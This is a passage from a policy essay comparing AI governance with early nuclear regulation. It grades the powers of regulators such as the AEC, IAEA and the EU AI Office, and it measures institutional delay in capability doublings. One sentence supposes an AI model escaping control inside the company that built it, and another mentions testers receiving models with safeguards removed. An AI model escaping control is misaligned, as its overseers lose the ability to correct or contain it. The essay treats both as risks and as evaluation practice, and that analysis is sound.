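- Licensing: do others need its permission before they start?
- Stopping: can it halt something already under way?
- Punishment: is there a penalty for refusing or for breaking the rules?

Each power gets one of three grades:

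- Yes means that a law in force gives the body this power over the main holders of the technology in its territory, whether or not they agree. It still counts if the body has to go through a court or a public prosecutor.
- Partly means that the power is in force but has a large gap. It may leave out important actors or activities, depend on an agreement that the other side had to sign first, or apply to rules that a company wrote for itself.
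- No means that the body can only ask. A power in a bill counts as no until it takes effect.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs, and similarly separates setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. It argues that each part fails without the others, because people ignore rules that nobody enforces, and enforcement without verification encourages secret cheating. This is a good reason not to add the grades into a total, since a body that can punish but not inspect may be weaker than its total would indicate.

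| Body | Information | Inspection | Standards | Licensing | Stopping | Punishment | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1947 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | $645 million allocated by mid-year; 4,133 staff |
| IAEA, 1957 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No safeguards staff |
| IAEA, under the NPT rules of 1971 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | $1.3 million for safeguards (1970) |
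| British institute, December 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |
| US AI centre, December 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Up to $10 million (2024) |
| EU AI Office, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Over 125 staff (2025) |
| California's regime, December 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No separate agency |

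Two bodies with the same grade may differ in what they can find out. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear materials have measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect tiny traces of hidden work on a routine visit. Someone examining one AI model has no comparable way to discover that the company has another.

### What the AEC could do in 1947

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 addressed the danger mainly through government ownership. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took title to all fissile material in the country, including any produced later, and compensated previous owners. It also became the only lawful owner of plants that could produce such material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the AEC's plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission.

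Private firms could still mine uranium, but once it was mined, nobody could sell, receive or export more than trivial amounts of ore without a licence. The AEC could demand reports on stocks and shipments, compel owners to sell it ore, and search for deposits on private land. Building or using a device that ran on atomic energy also required a licence, which the AEC could issue only after reporting to Congress on that use and waiting 90 days.

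Congress also controlled knowledge. The Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, except what the AEC chose to release. A person who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate people before they got access. Inventors had to report anything useful for making fissile material or atomic weapons to the AEC, and they could not patent an invention that had no other use. The AEC could not exchange information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

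All of this was enforceable through subpoenas, court injunctions, fines and prison terms. No AI regulator has anything close to this set of powers, and AI law has no counterpart to the secrecy rules.

The AEC still needed time to use its powers. Its *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) dates its first formal regulation, on transfers of uranium and thorium, to 17 March 1947. The regulation took effect two weeks later, 602 days after Hiroshima. By July the AEC was only starting to draft rules on the manufacture of production plants, and in the meantime it relied on export controls and contacts with manufacturers.

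The row of yes grades also leaves out a large exemption. The Act's licensing rules applied to any "person", and its definition of that word excluded the AEC, so the body that ran nearly all of the country's dangerous nuclear work needed no licence for it. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the AEC, and the president decided each year how much fissile material it should make, but no separate regulator could inspect it or shut it down.

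### How the IAEA came to inspect

The IAEA began in July 1957 with a statute that provided for inspections, but it had no inspectors or inspection rules, and no country had agreed to be inspected.

| Step | Date | Lag from Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA comes into being | July 1957 | 12.0 years |
| Its board approves safeguards for one reactor, in Japan | January 1959 | 13.4 years |
| First general rules, for small reactors | January 1961 | 15.5 years |
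| First inspection, in Norway | 1962 | About 17 years |
| Rules for reactors of any size | February 1964 | 18.5 years |
| Rules for all nuclear material in a country, under the NPT | March 1971 | 25.6 years |

David Fischer, who helped draft the statute and then worked at the agency for 25 years, traces these steps in *History of the IAEA*. The planners of the agency's first programme wrote little about safeguards because the West, the Soviet Union and several developing countries disagreed about what they should cover. In June 1958 India proposed to delay setting up a safeguards division. The board rejected this by 17 votes to 6, and the division got its first member the following month.

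By then the United States was already negotiating to supply reactors and fuel to Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, and was willing to let Euratom inspect itself. The American representative on the IAEA's board warned Washington that it "might just as well consider the IAEA finished". President Eisenhower and the State Department went ahead anyway, because they wanted a stronger Western Europe and because Euratom already had a working safeguards system while the IAEA had none. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

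The rules for inspectors that the board finally agreed on in June 1961 gave governments a great deal of control over inspections. A government could reject any individual inspector. It got at least a week's notice of a routine visit, chose the inspectors' route through the country, and could send its own officials with them. The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a Norwegian research reactor that produced practically no power.

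The Soviet Union began to support safeguards in June 1963, having earlier compared them to a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries, according to Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*. Fischer attributes the change mainly to Soviet worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. The United States then began to insist on IAEA inspection when it made or renewed agreements to supply nuclear technology outside Euratom. Nearly all its customers objected, but they gave in because they depended on American supplies. In June 1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 countries, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 countries, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

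All these agreements applied to particular plants or shipments, so a country could keep other facilities uninspected. The NPT closed most of that gap for members without nuclear weapons, which had to put virtually all their nuclear material under safeguards. A committee took eight months to write the rules, and the IAEA's board approved them in 1971. States had to account for their material, and the IAEA could check those accounts with its own measurements.

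Several of the grades for 1971 are still only "partly". The NPT did not require the five countries with nuclear weapons to accept any inspection. Elsewhere, inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed points in plants that the government had declared. West Germany, Japan and others had pressed for such limits to protect their industries from spying. Fischer considers these limits crucial, and in 1991 it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large weapons programme that the inspectors had missed. The IAEA could withdraw its own assistance from a violator and report it to the UN Security Council, but it couldn't fine anyone.

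The IAEA's founding date therefore makes nuclear governance look faster than it was, much as the British institute's date does for AI governance. The IAEA was founded 12 years after 1945, but international inspectors did not visit a nuclear site until 17 years after.

### The AI bodies in December 2026

The British institute and the US AI centre get "no" for every power. The British institute has no guaranteed access to models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that nothing ensures companies will disclose incidents either, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

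The scores should be dated because an institution's powers can change. The American grades would have been slightly higher in 2024, when President Biden's executive order still let the Commerce Department, which oversees the US AI centre, require reports from developers.

The EU AI Office is the strongest of the AI bodies in the table. It gets "partly" for standards because the AI Act itself sets the main duties, though Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the computing threshold for the strictest duties without a full new law. It also gets "partly" for stopping, because it can take a model off the European market but cannot stop a company from training or using the model in California.

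California gets "partly" for information because it requires reports only on certain risks and incidents. It also gets "partly" for standards because it requires developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. The table leaves out China's internet regulator, which would get several "yes" grades, though mostly for controlling what public chatbots produce.

Scoring by power breaks the tie between the national bodies. The AEC had all six powers 1.4 years after Hiroshima. Four years after ChatGPT's release, none of the AI bodies in the table has all six, and the AI Office got its main powers only after 3.7 years.

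AI governance gained international inspection powers faster than nuclear governance did. The AI Office is more like Euratom than the IAEA, since both belong to a group of friendly countries that had already agreed to make some laws together. Euratom was applying safeguards by the middle of 1958, almost 13 years after Hiroshima, so the AI Office got its inspection powers about nine years faster. Neither the AI Office nor Euratom had to inspect a rival superpower, the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.

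### Money and staff

The AEC had far more resources than any AI body has. According to its January 1947 *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the army programme it took over had more than 5,000 direct employees, and contractors employed another 50,000. By the end of May the AEC had 4,133 staff, or 41,513 including contractors' employees. It had received $645 million by mid-1947, which would be more than $9 billion today.

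Very little of this went to regulation. The AEC's largest expense was making fissile material, and fewer than 200 of its staff worked in Washington. The New York office that enforced its first regulation also bought its uranium. A comparison between 4,133 people and the staff of an AI institute would therefore mostly be between making bombs and testing software.

The IAEA's safeguards work is a better match. Its safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1.27 million in 1970 (about $11 million in today's money). The British institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government supercomputers (AI Security Institute). Even allowing for the high salaries of AI researchers, Britain alone spends several times as much on testing AI as the IAEA spent on checking the world's civilian reactors in 1970, the year the NPT came into force.

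Other AI bodies started with less. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on subjects other than frontier models. California has no dedicated agency, so its attorney general and emergency services office do the work alongside their other duties.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Weak bodies would matter less if companies kept their promises. The most thorough check so far concerns the White House commitments of 2023 on testing, security and openness. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company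 had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

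Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it lists fit only 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American institute.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Some high scores are misleading too. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, and half the companies did not make models that produce either. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything, because all 16 companies got credit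 for describing what their models can do, which they would do anyway to sell them.

In 2024, MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven companies that originally signed, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found progress on testing and on marking AI content, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. Their own results broadly agree.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. At least ten of the first 16 signatories had done so by then, counting xAI's draft. That is a better record than the White House scores might suggest, but publishing a framework is much easier than holding back a model that is too dangerous.

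Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can drop a promise to hold back. Its safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that pausing alone might not make the world safer. That may be true, but the same argument applied when the company made the promise. No outside body had to approve the change. Even California's law, already in force by then, lets developers rewrite their published frameworks if they explain why.

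Withdrawn promises also make compliance harder to measure. If researchers score companies only against promises still in force, a company can improve its score by promising less.

### The case for starting weak

When the UK government founded its institute, it argued that states could regulate AI effectively only if they first understood it better. On this view, a research institute is a sensible first stage. It hires experts, works out how to test models and learns which rules would be useful, and Parliament can give it powers later. A regulator founded in 2023 might have spent its first years enforcing badly designed rules, because nobody yet knew how to write good ones.

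The first half of this argument has held up well. The British institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on government pay. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes, including the American one, now use it. It also depended on the companies' trust to find weaknesses in unreleased models.

Three years after their founding, neither the British institute nor the US AI centre has gained any of the six powers. Proposals to give them such powers are pending in the British amendment of October 2026 and the American SAFE AI Act. The EU, by contrast, legislated for the AI Office's powers and fixed the date when they would start.

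The IAEA is the best historical example of a weak body that grew stronger. It practised on small reactors in the 1960s, and by the time the NPT required inspectors it had what Fischer calls "a tested verification system on which to build". Without those years, the 1971 rules would probably have taken longer to write and worked less well.

But governments let the inspectors in because the Soviet Union changed its mind in 1963 and the United States controlled reactor fuel, not because of expertise. The AI institutes have less to bargain with. Britain's can offer developers the classified knowledge they need to test properly for some national security risks, but a company can decline and release its model anyway.

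The IAEA also took more than 13 years to go from no powers to partial ones. At that pace, the British institute would gain partial powers in 2037.

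## Measuring speed against the growth of the technology

Many people who work on AI policy object to measuring delays in years, because companies release new frontier models every few months. A delay that did little harm in nuclear policy could make an AI rule obsolete before it took effect. If the British institute had to wait until 2037 for its first legal powers, the models it tested then would be very different from today's.

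### The pacing problem

The complaint that law lags behind technology is much older than AI. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the delay "cultural lag". One of his examples was compensation for injured workers, which American states introduced decades after factory machinery had made injuries common. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the delay is hard to avoid. Governments can still change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too many people depend on it to change it easily.

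Scholars now call this the pacing problem. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, quotes Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calling it "probably the greatest challenge" for effective governance. As an example, the report cites a complaint by Chris Meserole, head of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, that an international standard on managing AI risks took four to five years to develop.

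Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that AI makes the problem worse because it advances within months, whereas earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use. They want governments to build expertise and flexible legal powers now, before the risks are clear, because both take a long time to create. Nuclear weapons don't fit their contrast between AI and earlier technologies, since the bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, but their advice may still be right.

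### Counting doublings

Capability-relative speed replaces years with the growth of the technology itself. It takes some measure of the technology's power at the start date and again when an institution is in place, and counts the doublings in between:

doublings = log₂(end value ÷ start value)

Growth from 1 to 8 is three doublings. Researchers who know only the growth rate can divide the elapsed time by the doubling time, which gives the same count if growth was steady. For something that falls, such as a price, they count halvings. A low count means the institution arrived early in the technology's growth.

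### Warheads and explosive yield

The US government has declassified yearly totals for its nuclear stockpile.

| Year | US warheads | Doublings since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 1947 | 13 | 2.7 |
| 1949 | 170 | 6.4 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 11.4 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 13.9 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 13.7 |

The first warhead totals are so small that the choice of starting year greatly affects the number of doublings. Counting from the nine warheads of 1946 instead of the two of 1945 lowers every later figure by 2.2.

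From 1945 to 1949 the US nuclear stockpile doubled about every seven and a half months. Growth then slowed to five doublings in the eight years to 1957 and two and a half in the next ten. The NPT entered into force more than 12 years after the IAEA began work, but the stockpile grew by only 2.2 doublings in that time. Most of the doublings came before either the agency or the treaty existed.

Explosive yield grew unevenly. The Nagasaki bomb released as much energy as about 20 kilotons of TNT. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb of 15 megatons, which was 750 times as powerful. That is 9.6 doublings in eight and a half years, or one every 11 months on average, but more than five of them came in a single test in November 1952. The largest American test before then had yielded about 225 kilotons, and the first full-scale hydrogen device, tested that month, yielded about 10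 megatons.

### The length of task that AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI capability is the "time horizon", which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced with others at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

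A time horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. Models usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human time to what a new hire or freelancer would need, since someone who already knew the project would need less.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 48-fold in 20 months. That is about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal reports.

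That rate is too recent to apply to the whole period since ChatGPT. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days for models since 2023, compared with 196.5 days for the full series, which starts in 2019. At 130.8 days per doubling, the time horizon would have doubled 11.2 times between ChatGPT's release and 5 December 2026. If it reached 40 hours by the end of that period, the best model of November 2022 would have had a horizon of about one minute.

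### Computing power and price

Training compute, the number of operations developers use to train a model, has been doubling about every six months, according to the estimate cited earlier. At that rate, it has doubled eight times since ChatGPT's release.

The total stock of AI computing power has grown more slowly. *Our latest work*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, reports that it grew 2.6-fold over the past year, doubling every nine months. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold because it also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data.

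Epoch AI's price estimate shows the fastest change. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost falls 13-fold a year, halving about every 3.2 months. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

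The 13-fold figure is an average. The price of a new ability initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early drop reflects business decisions rather than better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about three-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

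A falling price also measures how quickly an existing ability reaches people who could not afford it before, rather than how quickly the technology grows more powerful. This spread matters most for misuse. Neither nuclear measure captures it, because a count of American warheads does not measure how cheaply another country could build one.

### Doublings before each institution

The table below counts time from the bombing of Hiroshima and from ChatGPT's release. It uses METR's 130.8-day doubling time, the six-month doubling time for training compute and Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall in price, and assumes each rate held throughout the period.

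| Step | Institution | Lag | Doublings (halvings for price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National body | AEC at work | 1.4 years | Warheads 2.2, yield about 0 |
| National body | British AI institute | 337 days | Task length 2.6, training compute 1.8, price 3.4 |
| Binding law | US Atomic Energy Act | 360 days | Warheads 2.2, yield about 0 |
| Binding law | China's chatbot rules | 258 days | Task length 2.0, training compute 1.4, price 2.6 |
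| Binding law | California's SB 53 | 3.1 years | Task length 8.6, training compute 6.2, price 11.4 |
| International promise | Nuclear test moratorium | 13.2 years | Warheads 11.8, yield 9.6 |
| International promise | Bletchley Declaration | 336 days | Task length 2.6, training compute 1.8, price 3.4 |
| Worldwide treaty in force | IAEA statute | 12.0 years | Warheads 11.4, yield 9.6 |
| Worldwide treaty in force | None for AI by 5 December 2026 | 4.0 years so far | Task length 11.2, training compute 8.0, price 14.9 |

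The comparison between the first national bodies is much the same in doublings as in years. The AEC and the British institute were each founded after about two doublings on most measures. The Bletchley Declaration came after far fewer doublings, and far fewer years, than the test moratorium.

AI governance took more years than nuclear governance to produce a law aimed at the technology's main dangers, and the gap is wider when measured in doublings. California's SB 53, the first law in force aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models, came after 8.6 doublings in task length, while the American nuclear law of 1946 came after 2.2 doublings of the stockpile. China's chatbot rules came as early as the American law, but they mostly concern what chatbots tell the public.

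Measuring by the technology's growth instead of in years changes the comparison most for treaties. Measured in years from the public shocks, an AI agency would match the IAEA if it started work by November 2034. But the IAEA started work after the American stockpile had doubled 11.4 times, and AI reaches that many doublings in far fewer years.

| Measure of AI growth | Rate | When it reaches 11.4 doublings |
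|---|---|---|
| Price of a given score | Falls 13-fold a year | Around 1 January 2026 |
| Task length since 2023 | Doubles every 130.8 days | Around 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Doubles every six months | August 2028 |
| Task length since 2019 | Doubles every 196.5 days | January 2029 |
| Total computing capacity | Grows 2.6-fold a year | March 2031 |

The dates vary by more than five years depending on the measure, but all of them fall before 2034. If the technology's growth matters more than the number of years, AI diplomats have less time than the nuclear precedent suggests, and by the price measure the deadline has already passed.

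### Early nuclear growth was fast too

The contrast between fast-moving AI and slow-moving nuclear technology, often drawn by people who invoke the pacing problem, fits the 1960s better than the 1940s. In the four years after Hiroshima, the American nuclear stockpile doubled 6.4 times. In the four years after ChatGPT's release, training compute doubled about eight times, and total computing capacity would have doubled about five and a half times at its current rate. Between 1947 and 1949, the stockpile doubled every six and a half months, almost as fast as training compute does now.

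The United States set up the Atomic Energy Commission near the start of this growth, but its job included making more bombs, so it managed most of the growth itself. A low count of doublings therefore doesn't show that an institution slowed the growth.

The American stockpile also stopped growing. It peaked in 1967, so an agreement in 1970 came when the country had fewer warheads than it had three years earlier. People governing AI can't count on a similar plateau. METR found no sign that the growth of time horizons was slowing, though nobody knows how long this pace will last.

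### What a doubling leaves out

The American nuclear stockpile had doubled 11.4 times when the IAEA opened in 1957, and AI time horizons have doubled 11.2 times since ChatGPT. This near match is a coincidence. Warheads and task length have no common unit, so the similar counts don't show that AI in 2026 is as dangerous as the American arsenal was in 1957.

Even on one measure, some doublings add more danger than others. Going from two bombs to nine gave the United States the means to destroy several more cities. By the 1960s another doubling added far less, because the arsenal could already destroy the Soviet Union. The trend also depends on the measure, since the stockpile's total explosive power peaked in 1960 but the number of warheads kept rising for seven more years.

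METR's measure has a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore jump from three minutes to 30 with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, but both steps are ten-fold increases, so both count as 3.3 doublings.

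The latest values are also uncertain. In March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a spread of 3.6 doublings. METR later warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

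The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with allowances for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This supports the count since ChatGPT, which depends on the doubling time. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

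### Arriving before a threshold

Counting doublings cannot measure the arrival of something new, because doubling zero always gives zero. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the American stockpile hardly changed, but the danger of nuclear war rose sharply because a second country could now fight one.

A more useful test may therefore be whether an institution was in place before a particular threshold was crossed. The IAEA was founded eight years after the first Soviet test and almost five years after the first hydrogen bomb. The NPT came too late to stop the first five nuclear powers, but many other countries that had the means to build a bomb had not yet done so.

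AI companies have set some thresholds for themselves, including one in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic would meet it if its models' capabilities advanced at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI was plausibly the cause. In a November 2026 filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

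Cotra, who works at METR, relied on an investigation her colleagues carried out inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises their estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The lower end would not meet the threshold. Anthropic also had METR remove some of the evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

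If Cotra is right, a company crossed this threshold before any public body had the power to make it slow its internal research. The SAFE AI Act could give the US government that power, but most of its measures would start in July 2028 at the earliest. If METR's 130.8-day doubling time held until then, the time horizon would double more than four times, from a week's work to about five months' work.

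### The case that ordinary institutions have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think the measures above track the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the adoption of those products. Only the invention of methods has been moving at the speed measured above. They argue that AI affects society through product development and adoption, which take decades.

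Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AI shows some of the same pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Courts and insurers that predict people's behaviour still mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. One American company's sepsis-detection tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Existing regulators already slow such uses, and governments can add rules as new dangers appear, as they did with new curbs on automated trading after a sudden market crash in 2010. On this view, a law that takes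 five years is still in time, because the harm it addresses takes longer to spread.

Some of the newest evidence suggests that METR's trend overstates how quickly AI is becoming useful at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on that trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the gap is growing, which matters more here because it means AI's usefulness at real work is doubling more slowly than its test results. A constant gap would not change the number of doublings.

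Models do worst at work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

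However, adoption has sped up since the essay's 2024 figures. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Falling prices also remove one of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

The larger weakness is that some harms don't need wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, not its development. That is plausible for biased hiring software or unsafe medical tools, which do more damage as more organisations use them, but less so for a model that helps one group make a biological weapon or escapes control inside the company that built it. Nuclear technology has caused both kinds of problem. Power stations spread over decades, which gave governments time to write safety rules, whereas the bomb destroyed a city the first time it was used in war.

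## Allowing for who owns the technology

The US government owned the American bomb and the plants that made it from the start, while private companies built power reactors under licence after 1954. Frontier AI belongs to companies, as those reactors did, although some of its dangers look more like the bomb's. Comparing AI governance only with the 1946 law gives Congress too much credit for speed, because that law mostly set rules for property the government already held.

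### Control without a bargain

The army hired companies to build and run its wartime plants. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and General Electric took over running it in 1946. Union Carbide ran uranium plants in Tennessee. These contractors did highly skilled work, but they owned neither the plants nor the product. The AEC could order more plutonium under its contracts, and it never needed a company's permission to inspect a reactor.

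Private rights to the technology were also weak. The U.S. Congress's *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* (1946) cancelled existing patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and compensated their owners. There was no nuclear industry yet to take part in the fight over that law.

To reach the same position with AI, a government would have to buy or seize the companies. The entire wartime bomb project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

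Ownership also let the government hide what it was doing. In April 1947, four months after the AEC started work, one of its officials ordered staff to classify documents about experiments on humans that might turn public opinion against the agency or lead to lawsuits. In December 1949 Hanford released a large amount of radioactive iodine into the air for a military experiment. People living downwind learned of it in 1986. A private operator would at least have had to answer to the AEC, whereas the AEC answered to a congressional committee that did much of its work in secret.

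### The opening of 1954 and the liability law of 1957

By 1954 the state monopoly was holding back civilian nuclear power. The Soviet Union connected a small nuclear station to its grid that June, Britain was building a larger one, and American manufacturers wanted to enter the business. President Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August. NRC's *History* describes it as the first law to make commercial nuclear power possible in the United States.

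Companies could now own reactors, but only with a licence from the AEC. A company first submitted its design and safety analysis to get a construction permit. After building the plant, it had to pass a second review before it could run it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* also gave the U.S. government ownership of all enriched uranium and plutonium, which companies had to lease until Congress changed the rule in 1964.

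The AEC published its detailed licensing rules in January 1956 and issued the first construction permits for large private power stations that May. In August 1957, General Electric received the first licence to run a power reactor, for a small plant in California.

Private ownership also raised the question of who would pay for an accident. The government had carried the risk while it owned the reactors, but a single accident could bankrupt a utility. An AEC study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Insurers were willing to cover only $60 million per plant, and manufacturers told Congress that they would not go ahead on those terms.

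Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1957. The Act added $500 million of government cover and capped total claims at the combined $560 million, about 8% of the study's worst case. This was a large favour to the industry, but the Act also required the AEC to hold public hearings on reactor licences and publish its safety advisers' reports. That gave outsiders information about private reactors that they didn't have about the government's own.

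Licensing was connected to private ownership in Britain too. A 1959 law required a licence for nuclear sites but exempted the state's Atomic Energy Authority, even though the Authority's reactor at Windscale had caught fire two years earlier.

### How governments get access to AI models

Governments dealing with AI started without the plants, the material or the experts. They first needed developers to let them examine their models, and the US government got this access by asking.

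OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, 1.7 years after ChatGPT's release. The agreements let the institute examine major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding, so a company could ignore the suggestions or stop providing models.

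Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still contain the knowledge to answer them, and testers want to measure that knowledge. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work takes place in classified settings.

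That is a lot of testing for a body with no power to demand anything. But according to the same announcement, the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. Such agreements can change whenever either side's priorities change. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

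### Executive Order 14409

President Trump tried to make early access more systematic on 2 June 2026, 3.5 years after ChatGPT's release. The text of the order, in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three main steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
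2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, makes that decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

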